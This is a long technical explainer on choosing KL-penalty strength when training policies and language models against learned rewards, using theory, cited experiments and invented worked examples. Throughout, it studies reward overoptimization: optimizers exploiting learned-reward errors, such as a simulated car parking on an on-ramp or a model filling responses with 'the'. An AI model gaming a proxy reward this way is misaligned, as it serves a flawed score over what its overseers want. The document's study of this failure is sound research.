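# Choosing regularization strength without the true reward or online evaluation

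## The coefficient and what it controls

Regularization strength sets how closely a trained system must keep to behaviour that people have already demonstrated. It is used when nobody can write the goal down as a formula, such as when engineers want a car to drive considerately or a chatbot to give helpful answers. They collect examples or judgements from people, fit a scoring function to them, and train a system to score highly. The fitted function is never quite right, so they also penalize the system for departing from the demonstrated behaviour, and β is the coefficient on that penalty. A large β keeps the system close to a copy of the demonstrator, while a small one lets it pursue a high score even where the scoring function is wrong.

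The ordinary way to choose β is to train a system at each of several values, try them all and keep the best. Often this is impossible because nobody can observe the true reward needed to compare the systems, and trying them may be unsafe.

Offline inverse reinforcement learning lacks both the true reward and online evaluation. Reinforcement learning trains a policy, a rule that gives each action a probability in each situation, to collect as much reward as possible. Inverse reinforcement learning starts from recorded behaviour and looks for a reward that would explain it. In the offline version, as *CLARE* (Yue, Wang and colleagues, 2023) defines it, the algorithm cannot interact with the environment and receives no reward signal. It has a fixed dataset of states and actions, some from an expert and perhaps some from less skilled operators.

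An algorithm first fits a reward to the demonstrations. Maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning, a standard method, searches for a reward under which the expert does as well as possible compared with every other policy, counting a bonus for randomness that is scaled by a temperature α. A second round of training then produces a new policy that maximizes the learned reward minus a penalty for departing from a reference policy. The reference is the demonstrator or, since the demonstrator's exact probabilities are unknown, a clone trained directly on the recorded actions by supervised learning.

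Errors enter when the reward is fitted. Yue and colleagues point out that the same behaviour can be optimal under many different rewards, and that expert records cover only some of the states a new policy might reach, so the learned reward has to extrapolate. Training language models from human preferences has the same structure, with a fine-tuned base model as the reference and a reward model fitted to people's choices between responses. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) note in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that a reward learned from data always has some error. They see the penalty's main purpose as keeping the policy near the kind of behaviour the reward model was trained on, where its errors are hopefully small.

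### The objective and its solution

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, write the objective for language models as

E_π[r(x)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where r is the learned reward, x is an output, π is the policy in training and π_ref is the reference. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of log(π(x)/π_ref(x)) over outputs drawn from π. With natural logarithms its unit is the nat. The policy that maximizes the objective has a closed form:

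π_β(x) = π_ref(x) · exp(r(x)/β) / Z

Z is the constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. The formula multiplies each reference probability by a factor that grows exponentially with learned reward, then divides by Z. This operation is called an exponential tilt. If one output has a learned reward β higher than another's, the tilt multiplies the odds of the first over the second by e, about 2.7.

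The proof is short, and *How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026) gives a version of it. Put the reward inside the logarithm, and the objective for any policy π becomes

β · log Z − β · KL(π ‖ π_β)

The first term does not depend on π. The second is never positive and is zero only when π equals π_β. So the tilt π_β is the unique optimum, and any other policy π has a lower objective value, by β times the divergence of π from π_β.

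π_β approaches the reference as β grows, and concentrates all its probability on the output with the highest learned reward as β shrinks towards zero. Korbak and colleagues call that concentration distribution collapse, and stress that it would happen even with a perfect reward, because maximizing reward alone includes no incentive for variety.

The paper also interprets the formula as Bayesian updating. The reference is the prior, the exponentiated reward is the evidence, and β discounts it. Under this interpretation, β should ideally reflect how much the learned reward can be trusted. But the paper acknowledges that the Bayesian view so far gives limited guidance on choosing hyperparameters, which include β.

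### Why β means nothing without the scale of the reward

The reward and the coefficient appear in the solution only as the ratio r/β. Doubling every learned reward changes the optimal policy unless β also doubles. Adding a constant to every reward doesn't change the policy, because Z absorbs it. If a β of 0.1 worked with one reward model, you therefore can't infer what will work with another unless you know how their scores compare. *Maximum a Posteriori Policy Optimisation* (Abdolmaleki, Springenberg and colleagues, 2018) describes this problem in robot-style control tasks, where the arbitrary relative scale of the reward and KL terms makes the coefficient hard to choose.

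In inverse reinforcement learning the arbitrariness has a visible source, the temperature α. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026), in *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove that fitting a maximum-entropy reward of the form α·log p amounts to the same problem as cloning the demonstrator with the policy p. If the fit is exact, then, one valid learned reward is r = α·log π_E, where π_E is the demonstrator's policy. Put that into the tilt, with the demonstrator as the reference, and the optimized policy is

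π_β ∝ π_E · exp((α/β) · log π_E) = π_E^(1+α/β)

Optimizing the recovered reward raises the demonstrator's probabilities to a power. For example, a demonstrator facing a single choice might pick the first option 80% of the time and the second 20%, with α = 1.

| β | Power | Odds, first to second | Probability of first | KL from demonstrator (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| no departure allowed | 1 | 4 to 1 | 0.80 | 0 |
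| 1 | 2 | 16 to 1 | 0.94 | 0.081 |
| 0.5 | 3 | 64 to 1 | 0.985 | 0.165 |
| 0.25 | 5 | 1,024 to 1 | 0.999 | 0.217 |

Fitting the same demonstrations with α = 2 doubles the learned reward, and β = 1 then gives 0.985 instead of 0.94. This change to the fitting step halves the effective strength of the penalty, even though β and the demonstrator are the same.

Even though the fit was perfect, the policy no longer behaves like the demonstrator. Sharpening away the 20% is an improvement if those choices were accidental, but a loss if the second option was right one time in five for reasons that the recorded state leaves out. The demonstrations look identical in both cases.

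The power formula holds state by state only for one-step choices like this one. In a task with many steps, optimization also takes later rewards into account, and this reward favors actions that lead to states where the demonstrator was predictable.

### Four ways to set the same distance

One way to address the scale problem is to limit the KL distance directly instead of choosing β. Abdolmaleki and colleagues did this by replacing the penalty in their policy update with a hard limit. *SPO* (2024), a later control algorithm, also uses a hard limit, on the grounds that it is in practice less sensitive to the scale of the reward.

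Under a divergence budget K, the optimal policy has the highest expected learned reward among all policies within K nats of the reference. Yang, Salamatian and colleagues (2024), in *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment*, show that this policy is again an exponential tilt, with the budget setting the exponent. Penalty and budget therefore give the same one-parameter family of policies. In the example, K = 0.081 gives the same policy as β = 1. If the learned reward is doubled, K = 0.081 still gives that policy, but the implied β becomes 2. Yang and colleagues also show that any policy that respects the budget and comes within ε of the best achievable learned reward has a KL of at most ε/β from the tilt, where β is the value the budget implies. Two competent optimizers with the same budget should therefore produce similar policies. Some training code combines the two controls by adjusting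 β during training to keep KL near a target.

A third control is the length of training. An optimizer starts at the reference and moves away from it in steps, so stopping early limits the distance. In the update that Abdolmaleki and colleagues derive, each step tilts the previous policy with a coefficient η. In the idealized case where the reward stays fixed and the task is a single choice, T steps are equivalent to one tilt of the reference with β = η/T. For example, four steps at η = 4 take the 0.8/0.2 demonstrator to 0.94, as does one step at β = 1.

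A penalty that looks strong at each step can therefore still let the policy move far from its starting point over many steps. *Building Math Agents with Multi-Turn Iterative Preference Learning* (2024) treats this as a design choice between a fixed reference, which keeps the policy near its starting point, and a reference updated to the latest policy at every iteration, which lets the total departure grow. *Diffusion Reinforcement Learning via Centered Reward Distillation* (2026) describes the same accumulation in image-style generative models.

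Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) made the best-known measurement of the KL penalty's effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They trained language models against a learned reward and scored the results with a gold model, a larger reward model that stood in for the true reward. When they varied the penalty, the gold score depended only on how far the policy had moved from its starting point. The penalty made the score level off sooner but did not improve the trade-off between distance and gold score, an effect they call "akin to early stopping". They warn that the result could be quite sensitive to other hyperparameters, and it comes from a single experimental setup.

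The last control needs no training at all. Best-of-n sampling draws n outputs from the reference and keeps the one with the highest learned reward. A larger n means harder selection and a larger departure. The usual formula for the distance is

KL = log n − (n−1)/n

which gives 0.19 nats for n = 2, about 1.8 for n = 16 and about 5.9 for n = 1,000. Because n enters through a logarithm, distance gets expensive quickly: Gao and colleagues had to go to n = 60,000 to reach 10 nats.

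Papers long treated this formula as exact, but *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proved that it is only an upper bound. Its counterexample is a reference with two equally likely outputs, where the true divergence cannot exceed log 2, about 0.69 nats, while the formula grows without limit as n increases. The formula also overestimates the divergence for the 0.8/0.2 demonstrator. The better of two draws is the second option only when both draws are the second option, so the first option's probability rises from 0.8 to 0.96. The true divergence is 0.11 nats, but the formula gives 0.19.

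The formula is nearly exact when repeated draws are rare, as they tend to be in long free-form text. If no single output has probability above δ, the error is at most 2n(n−1)δ. Applying the formula to a clinician's choice among a handful of treatments, where repeats are common, will overstate how far the policy has moved.

For long sequences and under certain assumptions, best-of-n comes close to the tilted policy itself, as well as matching its distance from the reference. Yang and colleagues prove this for a model that draws each token independently and a reward that adds up over tokens, with n equal to the exponential of the budget. In their three-symbol example, with ten-symbol sequences and a budget of 0.11 nats per symbol, n is about 3 and the average output composition nearly matches that of the tilted policy. *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (Balasundaram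 and Rameshwar, 2026) extends the result to sequences in which each token depends on a limited stretch of recent context. It also shows that, for a single output with n set from the budget by the formula above, the match is exact only when the learned reward, over draws from the reference, has a cumulative distribution that rises exponentially to a cap, a condition no finite vocabulary satisfies exactly.

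*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) replaced best-of-n with an exponential tilt over pools of 8,192 sampled responses per prompt and found the same scaling pattern in the gold reward.

All of this concerns ideal optimizers. Gao and colleagues found that real reinforcement learning used far more KL than best-of-n to produce both the gains and the eventual damage, and they advise against using KL to compare methods. Some changes to a policy increase KL without affecting the reward, while a small, well-aimed change can alter behaviour a great deal with very little KL. Lambert reports the same gap between the two methods in *Over Optimization*, a chapter of his online book on training from human feedback. So the four controls move a policy along roughly one path, but a KL distance found to be safe with best-of-n can't be used as the limit for a reinforcement-learning run.

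### Two things are missing

None of these controls indicates how strongly to regularize. Finding the right strength by experiment requires trial runs of the candidate policies and the true reward to score them. Fields differ in which of these they lack.

In robotics there is usually no formula for the true reward, though a person watching a robot arm can often tell whether it packed a box. Trial runs are possible but slow, and a bad policy can break the hardware or hurt someone. A team might be able to test a few candidates but not fifty. For driving on public roads, even a few may be too many.

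Medicine often lacks both the true reward and online evaluation. A hospital cannot treat patients under eight untested policies to learn which β was best. Its records contain outcomes such as survival, but these capture only part of what clinicians value and are available only for the treatments that patients received.

Language-model developers can draw thousands of responses from every candidate at little cost and risk, but they cannot observe what those responses are worth to users. Human judgements can approximate this value, but Gao and colleagues explain that accurate estimates take many labels, particularly when the differences between policies are small. They used a gold model to avoid this expense. Most of the measured evidence on regularization strength comes from language models, so it bears directly on how to choose without the true reward, and much less on how to choose without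 running the candidates.

### Measuring a good pick

A selection procedure picks one candidate from a trained set, such as one policy for each of five values of β. Three measures describe how well it does. Selection regret is the true value of the best candidate minus the true value of the one chosen. Rank correlation compares the procedure's ranking of all the candidates with their true ranking. With m candidates and no ties, Spearman's rank correlation is 1 − 6·Σd²/(m(m²−1)), where d is the difference between a candidate's two ranks. It ranges from −1 for a reversed order to 1 for a perfect match. The third measure is the share of cases in which the procedure picks the best candidate.

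These can disagree badly. Suppose, with invented numbers, that β values of 4, 2, 1, 0.5 and 0.25 yield policies with true values of 50, 60, 70, 68 and 20.

| Procedure | β chosen | Regret | Rank correlation | Best chosen? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct order, except that the top two are swapped | 0.5 | 2 | 0.9 | no |
| Order by learned reward | 0.25 | 50 | −0.1 | no |
| Best one first, the other four reversed | 1 | 0 | 0 | yes |

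The naive procedure, in the second row, always errs toward too small a β, because a smaller β permits more learned reward and so the smallest candidate β scores highest. It picks the worst policy, while the procedure in the third row picks the best, even though their rank correlations are nearly the same. The procedure in the first row misses the best policy but picks one that is almost as good.

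Regret is the measure that matters for someone who has to deploy one policy. It is in the units of the true reward, so comparing it across tasks requires normalization, such as dividing by the gap between the best and worst candidates. It is also relative to the candidates, so a procedure can have zero regret on a grid where every β was too small. The share of correct picks needs a baseline, since a random choice among five candidates is right one time in five.

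All three measures require the candidates' true values. Researchers can compute these measures in a simulator, or with a gold model in place of the true reward, but a practitioner who has to choose β cannot.

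## Why the best strength depends on an unseen error

As β falls, a policy gains true reward for as long as the learned reward is a good guide, and loses it once the optimizer starts finding outputs that the learned reward overrates. The best β sits at the turning point, and for an ideal optimizer you can say exactly where that is. Write r* for the true reward and r for the learned one. Differentiating the expected true reward of the tilted policy π_β with respect to 1/β gives

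d E[r*] / d(1/β) = Cov(r*, r)

with the covariance taken over outputs that π_β itself produces. Loosening the penalty helps while the two rewards still rise and fall together among those outputs, and hurts once they move in opposite directions. If the learned reward were perfect, the covariance would be a variance, which is never negative, and any penalty would just cost reward. With an imperfect one, the peak is where the covariance crosses zero. To find it you need the true reward of the optimized policy's outputs, which tend to be the ones least like the data.

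β can't discount the errors in the learned reward without discounting the rest of it too. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) models the learned reward as a weighted sum of true acceptability and a spurious component. The exponential of a sum is a product, so the tilt splits into one factor that favours good outputs and another that favours outputs with the spurious feature. β divides both exponents, so raising it weakens both the benefit and the damage. Which of them matters more depends on how the spurious component varies with true acceptability.

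### The measured curve

Gao and colleagues were the first to measure this rise and fall carefully. They used a gold model with 6 billion parameters to label 100,000 pairs of responses, marking the higher-scoring response in each as preferred. They trained reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90,000 of the pairs, then optimized a 1.2-billion-parameter language model against each reward model and tracked the gold score. Except in the experiments on the KL penalty itself, the reinforcement-learning runs had no such penalty, so the policy moved further from its starting point as training went on.

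Two formulas fit the results. With d = √K, where K is the KL divergence from the starting policy, the gain in gold score was

best-of-n: R = d(a − b·d)

reinforcement learning: R = d(a − b·log d)

In both formulas, a sets how much early optimization helps and b sets how quickly the damage builds up. The team chose the best-of-n formula after seeing data up to about 6 nats, and it then correctly predicted the results out to about 10. The authors note that the other formula is probably wrong for very small distances because its slope at zero is infinite.

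The best-of-n curve peaks at d = a/(2b), where the gain is a²/(4b). A caption in the paper gives a/(2b) as the maximum score, but it is the value of d at the peak. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a = 1 and b is either 0.1 or 0.2.

| Budget K (nats) | Gain if b = 0.1 | Gain if b = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 6.25 | 1.875 | 1.25 (peak) |
| 25 | 2.5 (peak) | 0 |

Doubling b cuts the best budget to a quarter. A team that uses 25 nats because that worked for the last reward model gets nothing at all from this one, while a team that stays at 6.25 when it could have gone to 25 still collects three quarters of the available gain. (Nobody would reach 25 nats by best-of-n, which would take about 200 billion samples per prompt. The arithmetic is the point here.)

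In reinforcement learning, the best budget is even more sensitive to a and b, if the formula holds. The curve peaks at d = e^(a/b − 1), so the best d grows exponentially with a/b. With a = 1, lowering b from 0.5 to 0.4 raises the best budget from 7.4 nats to 20. Gao and colleagues' reinforcement-learning fits used the same a for every size of reward model, so the peak's location varied only with b.

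Finding b requires the gold score. The learned score isn't enough, because it kept rising roughly in proportion to d after the gold score had started to fall. The team also looked for a formula for the learned score, but found none that fit satisfactorily.

Larger reward models gave curves with a smaller b. More preference data helped too, although reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance at any size. Policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same KL, so policy size hardly mattered. In this setup, the best KL budget therefore depended mainly on the reward model, and a budget tuned for one reward model is no guide to the budget for another.

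Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for how a and b change with the amount of data. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* examined the effect of data size using a 70-billion-parameter gold model and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The gain at the peak grew roughly with the square root of log M, where M is the number of comparisons. For the smallest reward model, plain log M fitted almost as well (R² of 0.990 against 0.992), so the slow growth is more certain than its exact form. In the paper's theory, which assumes normally distributed rewards, the best budget also grows with the data. But the experimenters located each peak using gold scores, which practitioners don't have.

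### The kind of error matters as well as its size

It is tempting to think that β should depend on how accurate the learned reward is. If you knew it agreed with people 70% of the time, say, perhaps you could look up the right penalty. Gao and colleagues give a reason why this won't do. Suppose the learned reward equals the true reward plus independent noise, both normally distributed. Among outputs with a given learned reward, the expected true reward then rises by a fixed fraction of every extra point:

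Var(true) / (Var(true) + Var(noise))

If the true reward and the error have equal variance, half of each point gained in learned reward is a gain in true reward, and the true reward never falls, even under strong optimization. So a learned reward with a lot of this noise needs no penalty to prevent overoptimization, while a more accurate learned reward might need a strong penalty if its errors are concentrated where optimization leads.

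The measured curves do turn down, so the downturn must have another cause. The paper attributes most of it to outputs unlike those the reward model was trained on. If longer answers were always better in the training data, the reward model learns to score longer answers higher, and an optimizer will keep lengthening answers after the added length stops improving them.

They also print the responses that best-of-n picked for a riddle, "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With n = 10 it picked "A sponge", which had a learned score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. With n = 100 it picked a sentence about a tornado, which had a higher learned score (0.90) but a lower gold score (−0.34). With n = 30,000 it picked a pothole, which the gold model scored above the sponge, and this suggests some caution about gold models too. Results for single questions are erratic like this, and the smooth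 curves appear only in averages over many prompts.

### The same hump without a reward model

Some methods skip the separate reward model. Rearranging the tilt formula gives r = β·log(π/π_ref) plus a constant, so any policy implies a reward. Direct preference optimization (DPO) puts this implied reward into the loss normally used to train a reward model, and trains the policy so that its implied reward fits people's choices. With no separate reward model to exploit, β might seem to matter less.

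In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) trained models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts. They used DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC, at seven values of β. GPT-4 compared the summaries with human-written ones, and they used the win rate in place of a gold score. With all three methods, the win rate rose and then dropped as β fell and KL grew. In runs with wide KL budgets, the best checkpoint often came after only a quarter of the data.

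Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning fitted these win rates with half the error of a quadratic in KL. A quadratic in d, the best-of-n form, fitted about as well, so the rise and fall in win rate is better established than any particular equation for it. The location of the peak also varied. The 1-billion-parameter model started to overoptimize almost at once, while the 6.9-billion-parameter model trained with IPO showed little or no decline.

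Rafailov and colleagues also checked whether training statistics could identify the good runs. For DPO and SLiC, a policy's accuracy at predicting held-out preferences had little or no correlation with its win rate. For IPO the correlation was weak, and it arose only because larger models were better at both. Among models of the same size, accuracy did not help predict win rate, and training loss was no more useful.

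### Two worlds with the same data

Those results are about particular statistics, and a better one might exist. A small invented example shows why there are limits to what any statistic can do here.

A clinician treats a condition with A in 49.5% of cases, B in 49.5% and C in 1%. A team trains a reference policy to imitate the clinician and fits a reward of 1 for A, 0 for B and 5 for C. The rewards for A and B are correct, but the reward for C is an extrapolation. The clinician behaves identically in two scenarios, one where the true reward for C is 5 and one where it is −5.

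| β | Probability of C | True value if C is worth 5 | True value if C is worth −5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| no departure allowed | 0.01 | 0.55 | 0.45 |
| 5 | 0.02 | 0.66 | 0.42 |
| 2 | 0.09 | 0.99 | 0.14 |
| 1 | 0.45 | 2.64 | −1.83 |

A smaller β is always better in the good world. In the bad world, the team should keep the clinician's policy unchanged, because no β improves on it by more than a negligible amount and β = 1 does far worse.

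The probability that fifty recorded decisions contain no instance of C is 0.99^50, or about 0.6. Even if C does appear, the record shows only that the clinician chose it, not what it was worth. The data have the same distribution in both worlds, so any procedure that uses only the data has the same chance of picking any given β in both. This includes cross-validation and a neural network trained to choose β. Adding more choices by the same clinician doesn't help.

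The cautious choice, β = 5, gives up 1.98 in the good world compared with β = 1, while β = 1 gives up 2.24 in the bad world compared with β = 5. Choosing randomly between them with suitable probabilities reduces the larger of the two expected losses to about 1.05, and no rule for choosing between these two values from the data can guarantee a smaller expected loss.

Preference data has the same gap. Rafailov and colleagues give a case with three possible responses and two judgements, one preferring the first response to the second and the other the reverse. Splitting the probability evenly between those two responses minimizes the DPO loss, but so does putting all of it on the third, which nobody has judged. They also trained small networks on a toy decision tree with three demonstrated paths and a single preference between two of them. DPO, IPO and SLiC all moved substantial probability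 onto paths that appeared nowhere in the data, at β values of 0.01, 0.1 and 0.5.

### What would break the tie

To choose between the worlds, the team needs information that isn't in the records, such as a bound on the error. If the learned reward can't be wrong by more than 2 anywhere, then C is worth at least 3, so the bad world is impossible and the team should use β = 1. Formulas that compute β from an error bound work this way, and the β they give is only as reliable as the bound.

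The team could also choose using a prior probability. Of the two values, β = 1 has the higher expected value if the team gives the good world a probability above 0.53. Because this threshold is close to even, two reasonable people who disagree slightly about an untested drug could choose very different policies.

Inverse reinforcement learning usually makes its own assumption about the demonstrator. In the maximum-entropy model, people choose better options exponentially more often, so the rarity of C is evidence that C is a poor option, and a learned reward of 5 looks suspicious. This inference is reasonable if the clinician has tried C and knows what it does. It fails if clinicians avoid C because it is new, expensive or out of stock, and those are the cases in which a policy might improve on their choices.

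The team could also ask someone to judge C. A single trustworthy judgement would settle the matter, but further demonstrations by the same clinician could not, however many the team collected.

### When no penalty is strong enough

In the example, a large β at least limited the harm. At β = 5, the team did 0.03 worse in the bad world than it would have by doing nothing. But Kwa and colleagues proved that under some conditions, even a large β is not enough to limit the harm.

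The conditions concern the tail of the learned reward, meaning how quickly very high scores become rare among the reference policy's outputs. They call a distribution heavy-tailed if, for every positive t, the probability of exceeding x, multiplied by e^(tx), goes to infinity as x grows, so extreme values become rare more slowly than any exponential. They first prove that if the learned reward is heavy-tailed under the reference and has a finite mean, then for any target reward and any positive KL limit, some distribution has a mean reward above the target and a KL divergence from the reference below the limit.

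The proof moves a small amount of probability onto very high scores. Suppose scores exceed x with probability 1/x³ for x above 1. Raising the probability of a score above 1,000 to 1% increases the mean by about 15 and adds 0.15 nats of KL divergence. Raising the probability of a score above 100,000 to 0.01% increases the mean by the same amount but adds only 0.0024 nats. The divergence needed for the same gain keeps shrinking as the threshold rises. With an exponential tail, where scores exceed x with probability e^(−x), the first change increases the mean by only 10 and adds 9.9 nats.

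The penalty is β times KL, so β hardly matters if KL can be made negligible. In the closed-form solution, the constant Z is infinite for every β, so the tilted policy doesn't exist. If the true reward has a light tail and only the errors have a heavy one, a policy can get unlimited learned reward while its true reward stays about the same as the reference policy's. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target.

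The result extends from distributions to policies if actions have deterministic consequences and the return depends only on the final state. Text generation meets both conditions, since each step appends a token and the reward model scores the finished response. Controlling a robot or treating a patient generally doesn't, so for offline inverse reinforcement learning the theorem directly covers one-step choices and is only a warning about longer sequences of decisions.

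The result also concerns which policies exist, not which ones training will find. The authors say that the harmful low-KL policies are not a unique optimum. They think an optimizer is more likely to let both reward and KL grow, which might allow the true reward to grow too. They consider a cap on KL riskier in this respect than a penalty. In a demonstration, they trained a 1-billion-parameter model on a reward with an artificial heavy-tailed bonus for the word "the", automatically adjusting the penalty to target a KL of 0.5. The model wrote sensible text for a while, then filled its responses with "the" as the learned reward passed a billion.

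Clipping the reward to a bounded range formally removes the problem, but it can introduce a new error when the true reward has extreme values, as with financial returns. Another remedy is to replace KL with a different divergence. In *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) use Rényi divergence. This family includes KL as a limiting case and, at order 2, equals the logarithm of one plus the chi-squared divergence. In the 1/x³ example, the order-2 divergence rises from 11.5 to 16.1 as the threshold moves from 1,000 to 100,000, while the KL divergence falls. For a broad class of tails heavier than exponential, they prove that a fixed limit on the Rényi divergence keeps the learned reward finite. That rules out the runaway case, but the limit still has to be chosen, and a finite learned reward can still be misleading.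 The theory for KL itself is less developed. *Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation under Misspecification* (2026) proves guarantees for imperfect reward models with light-tailed noise and leaves heavy tails to future work.

Kwa and colleagues examined how heavy the tails of the scores are in two open reward models, a 1.4-billion-parameter model built on Pythia and the 7-billion-parameter Starling. Scores for 16,000 responses written by a Llama chat model looked roughly normal, hence light-tailed. On 30,000 strings of random tokens, the Pythia model's scores also looked normal, and Starling's were ambiguous. Since sampling rarely reaches the extreme tail, they also searched for token sequences that Starling overrated. A policy that used the best one they found 1% of the time would diverge from the Llama model by about 13 nats but gain less than 0.03 in mean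 reward, which is very little for that much divergence. This is decent evidence that these two models are safe from the catastrophic case, though the search covered a tiny part of the space, and a light-tailed reward suggests but doesn't prove that the errors are light-tailed.

But then why did Gao and colleagues see overoptimization at all? Kwa and colleagues also prove that if the errors are light-tailed and independent of the true reward, and the true reward has no upper limit, it grows without bound as β shrinks to zero. Their explanation is that the errors are not independent: whatever makes the reward model overrate a response may also make the response worse. Nor is it enough for the errors to average out to zero at every level of true reward. They give an example in which true reward is normal with mean 0 and variance 1, and the learned reward is exact except where the true reward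 lies between −1 and 1, where it has normal noise with variance 4. Select for higher and higher learned reward, and the outputs that survive are increasingly the mediocre ones with lucky noise, so their average true reward tends to 1 instead of growing without bound. (The paper gives the limit as 0, but the survivors gather at the top of the noisy range, where they need the least luck.)

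## Computing the strength from an assumed error or the amount of data

If you assume how wrong the learned reward is, you can calculate how strongly to regularize. Researchers have derived formulas that use either the correlation between the learned and true rewards, the angle between them, or their mean squared difference. Another formula uses only the number of preference comparisons.

### A coefficient from the correlation

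In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) start from ρ, the correlation between learned and true reward over the states and actions that the reference policy visits. They assume nothing about how the two rewards compare elsewhere. In one of their examples, a few computer-controlled cars merge among human drivers on a simulated highway. Average speed correlates with short commutes as long as the cars drive as people do. But a car can also raise the average speed by parking on the on-ramp, so that highway traffic never has to slow down to let anyone in, and the commuters stuck behind it never arrive.

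The formula measures distance between occupancy measures. A policy's occupancy measure μ is the discounted frequency with which it visits each state and takes each action there. The chi-squared divergence χ² is the average of μ_π/μ_ref − 1 over the visits of the new policy π, and it is infinite if π ever does something the reference never does. The theorem gives a lower bound on the true improvement of any policy:

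(true gain)/σ* ≥ (1/ρ) · [ (learned gain)/σ − √(1−ρ²) · √χ² ]

A gain is the policy's average reward minus the reference's. σ* and σ are the standard deviations of the true and learned rewards under the reference.

The proof starts by rescaling both rewards to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 under the reference. The learned reward then equals ρ times the true reward plus a remainder with standard deviation √(1−ρ²). By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, changing the policy can't shift the average of any quantity by more than its standard deviation times √χ². So at most √(1−ρ²)·√χ² of the gain in learned reward can be spurious.

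It follows that a team should maximize the learned reward minus λ·√χ², with

λ = σ · √(1−ρ²)

A correlation of 0.5 gives λ = 0.87σ, 0.9 gives 0.44σ and 0.99 gives 0.14σ. The formula adjusts for the arbitrary scale of the learned reward, since doubling the reward doubles σ and therefore λ. Its largest value is σ, at which no policy scores better than the reference.

The bound can also be used to check an existing policy. Suppose a candidate gained 1.5 standard deviations of learned reward at a chi-squared divergence of 4. The bracket is positive if √(1−ρ²) is below 0.75, so the true reward must have improved if ρ is above 0.66. The team can then discuss whether 0.66 is a plausible value for ρ, which is easier than discussing λ directly.

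### What the formula does with a wrong correlation

The clinician in the earlier example chose treatments A and B 49.5% of the time each and C 1% of the time, and the team's learned rewards were 1, 0 and 5. Over the clinician's choices, the correlation between the learned and true rewards is 1 if C is really worth 5, but only 0.005 if C is worth −5, because the error on C nearly cancels the agreement on A and B. The table shows the policy that maximizes the penalized objective for several assumed correlations.

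| Assumed ρ | λ | Probability of C | True value if C is worth 5 | True value if C is worth −5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 5 | −5 |
| 0.9 | 0.44σ | 1 | 5 | −5 |
| 0.5 | 0.87σ | 0.11 | 1.45 | 0.33 |
| 0.005 | 1.00σ | 0.09 | 1.37 | 0.45 |
| no departure allowed | – | 0.01 | 0.55 | 0.45 |

In the bad world, the correct correlation gives a true value of 0.450, just above the clinician's 0.445, as the theorem guarantees. An assumed correlation of 0.5 does worse than the clinician, and 0.9 does as badly as no penalty. But the team can't learn the correct correlation from its records. If C doesn't appear in them, the correlation over the treatments that do appear is exactly 1.

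The probability of C jumps from 11% to 100% because the penalty is on the root of the divergence. Along any straight line away from the reference, the learned gain and √χ² both grow in proportion to the distance. So if a small step improves the penalized objective, a bigger step in the same direction improves it more, and the ideal policy either stays at the reference or moves until some action has zero probability. In all four penalized rows, that action is B. λ therefore behaves more like a switch than the β of a KL penalty does, and a moderate error in ρ can have a drastic effect.

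### How close the formula came to the best coefficient

Laidlaw and colleagues tested the penalty in five environments: the highway, a simulated pandemic where the policy sets lockdown levels, a simulator of diabetes patients where it doses insulin, a small gridworld where a robot waters tomatoes, and a language model. In all but the language model, the imperfect reward was written by hand. The pandemic reward, for instance, left out the political cost of lockdowns, and the diabetes reward weighted the price of insulin above the patient's health. All the training was online, with new trajectories sampled from the current policy at every iteration. The researchers estimated the ratio μ_π/μ_ref by training a neural network to distinguish the policy's visits from the reference policy's.

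In all five environments, the policies ended far below the reference without a penalty and above it with the best coefficient. But the researchers picked that coefficient by true reward, so the main results show that a good coefficient exists, but not whether the formula would find it. The paper's text and tables give no value of ρ for any environment, so readers can't calculate the formula's own λ.

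The appendix does list the true reward at every coefficient tried, along with σ for the four simulated tasks. This makes it possible to put the best coefficients on the formula's scale (medians over five training runs, with the penalty on state–action occupancy):

| Task | Reference policy | Best λ | True reward at best λ | At 0.5σ | At σ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | 0.2σ | −1.15 | −1.38 | −1.85 |
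| Pandemic | −12.26 | 0.02σ | −11.17 | −12.34 | −12.20 |
| Glucose (thousands) | −72.6 | 0.2σ | −47.5 | −50.9 | −113.3 |
| Gridworld | 5.86 | 0.2σ | 9.17 | 8.61 | 7.99 |

The formula gives 0.2σ when ρ is 0.98, and 0.02σ only when ρ is 0.9998. These are very high correlations for rewards that led to disaster without a penalty, so the formula probably errs on the cautious side. Even at 0.5σ, which corresponds to a ρ of 0.87, the policies kept 80% to 86% of the best gain in traffic, glucose and the gridworld, but they kept none of it in the pandemic task.

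Setting the coefficient too low reduced the true reward much more. Halving the best coefficient lowered the true reward to −27.16 in the pandemic task, and using a quarter of the best coefficient lowered it to −54.35 in the traffic task.

In one entry, the glucose policy did much worse than the reference at λ = σ, which in theory should be safe whatever the correlation. The theorem covers only policies that maximize the objective, and the likely cause of the discrepancy is the approximate training, which had to estimate the divergence with a network and clip the penalty for stability.

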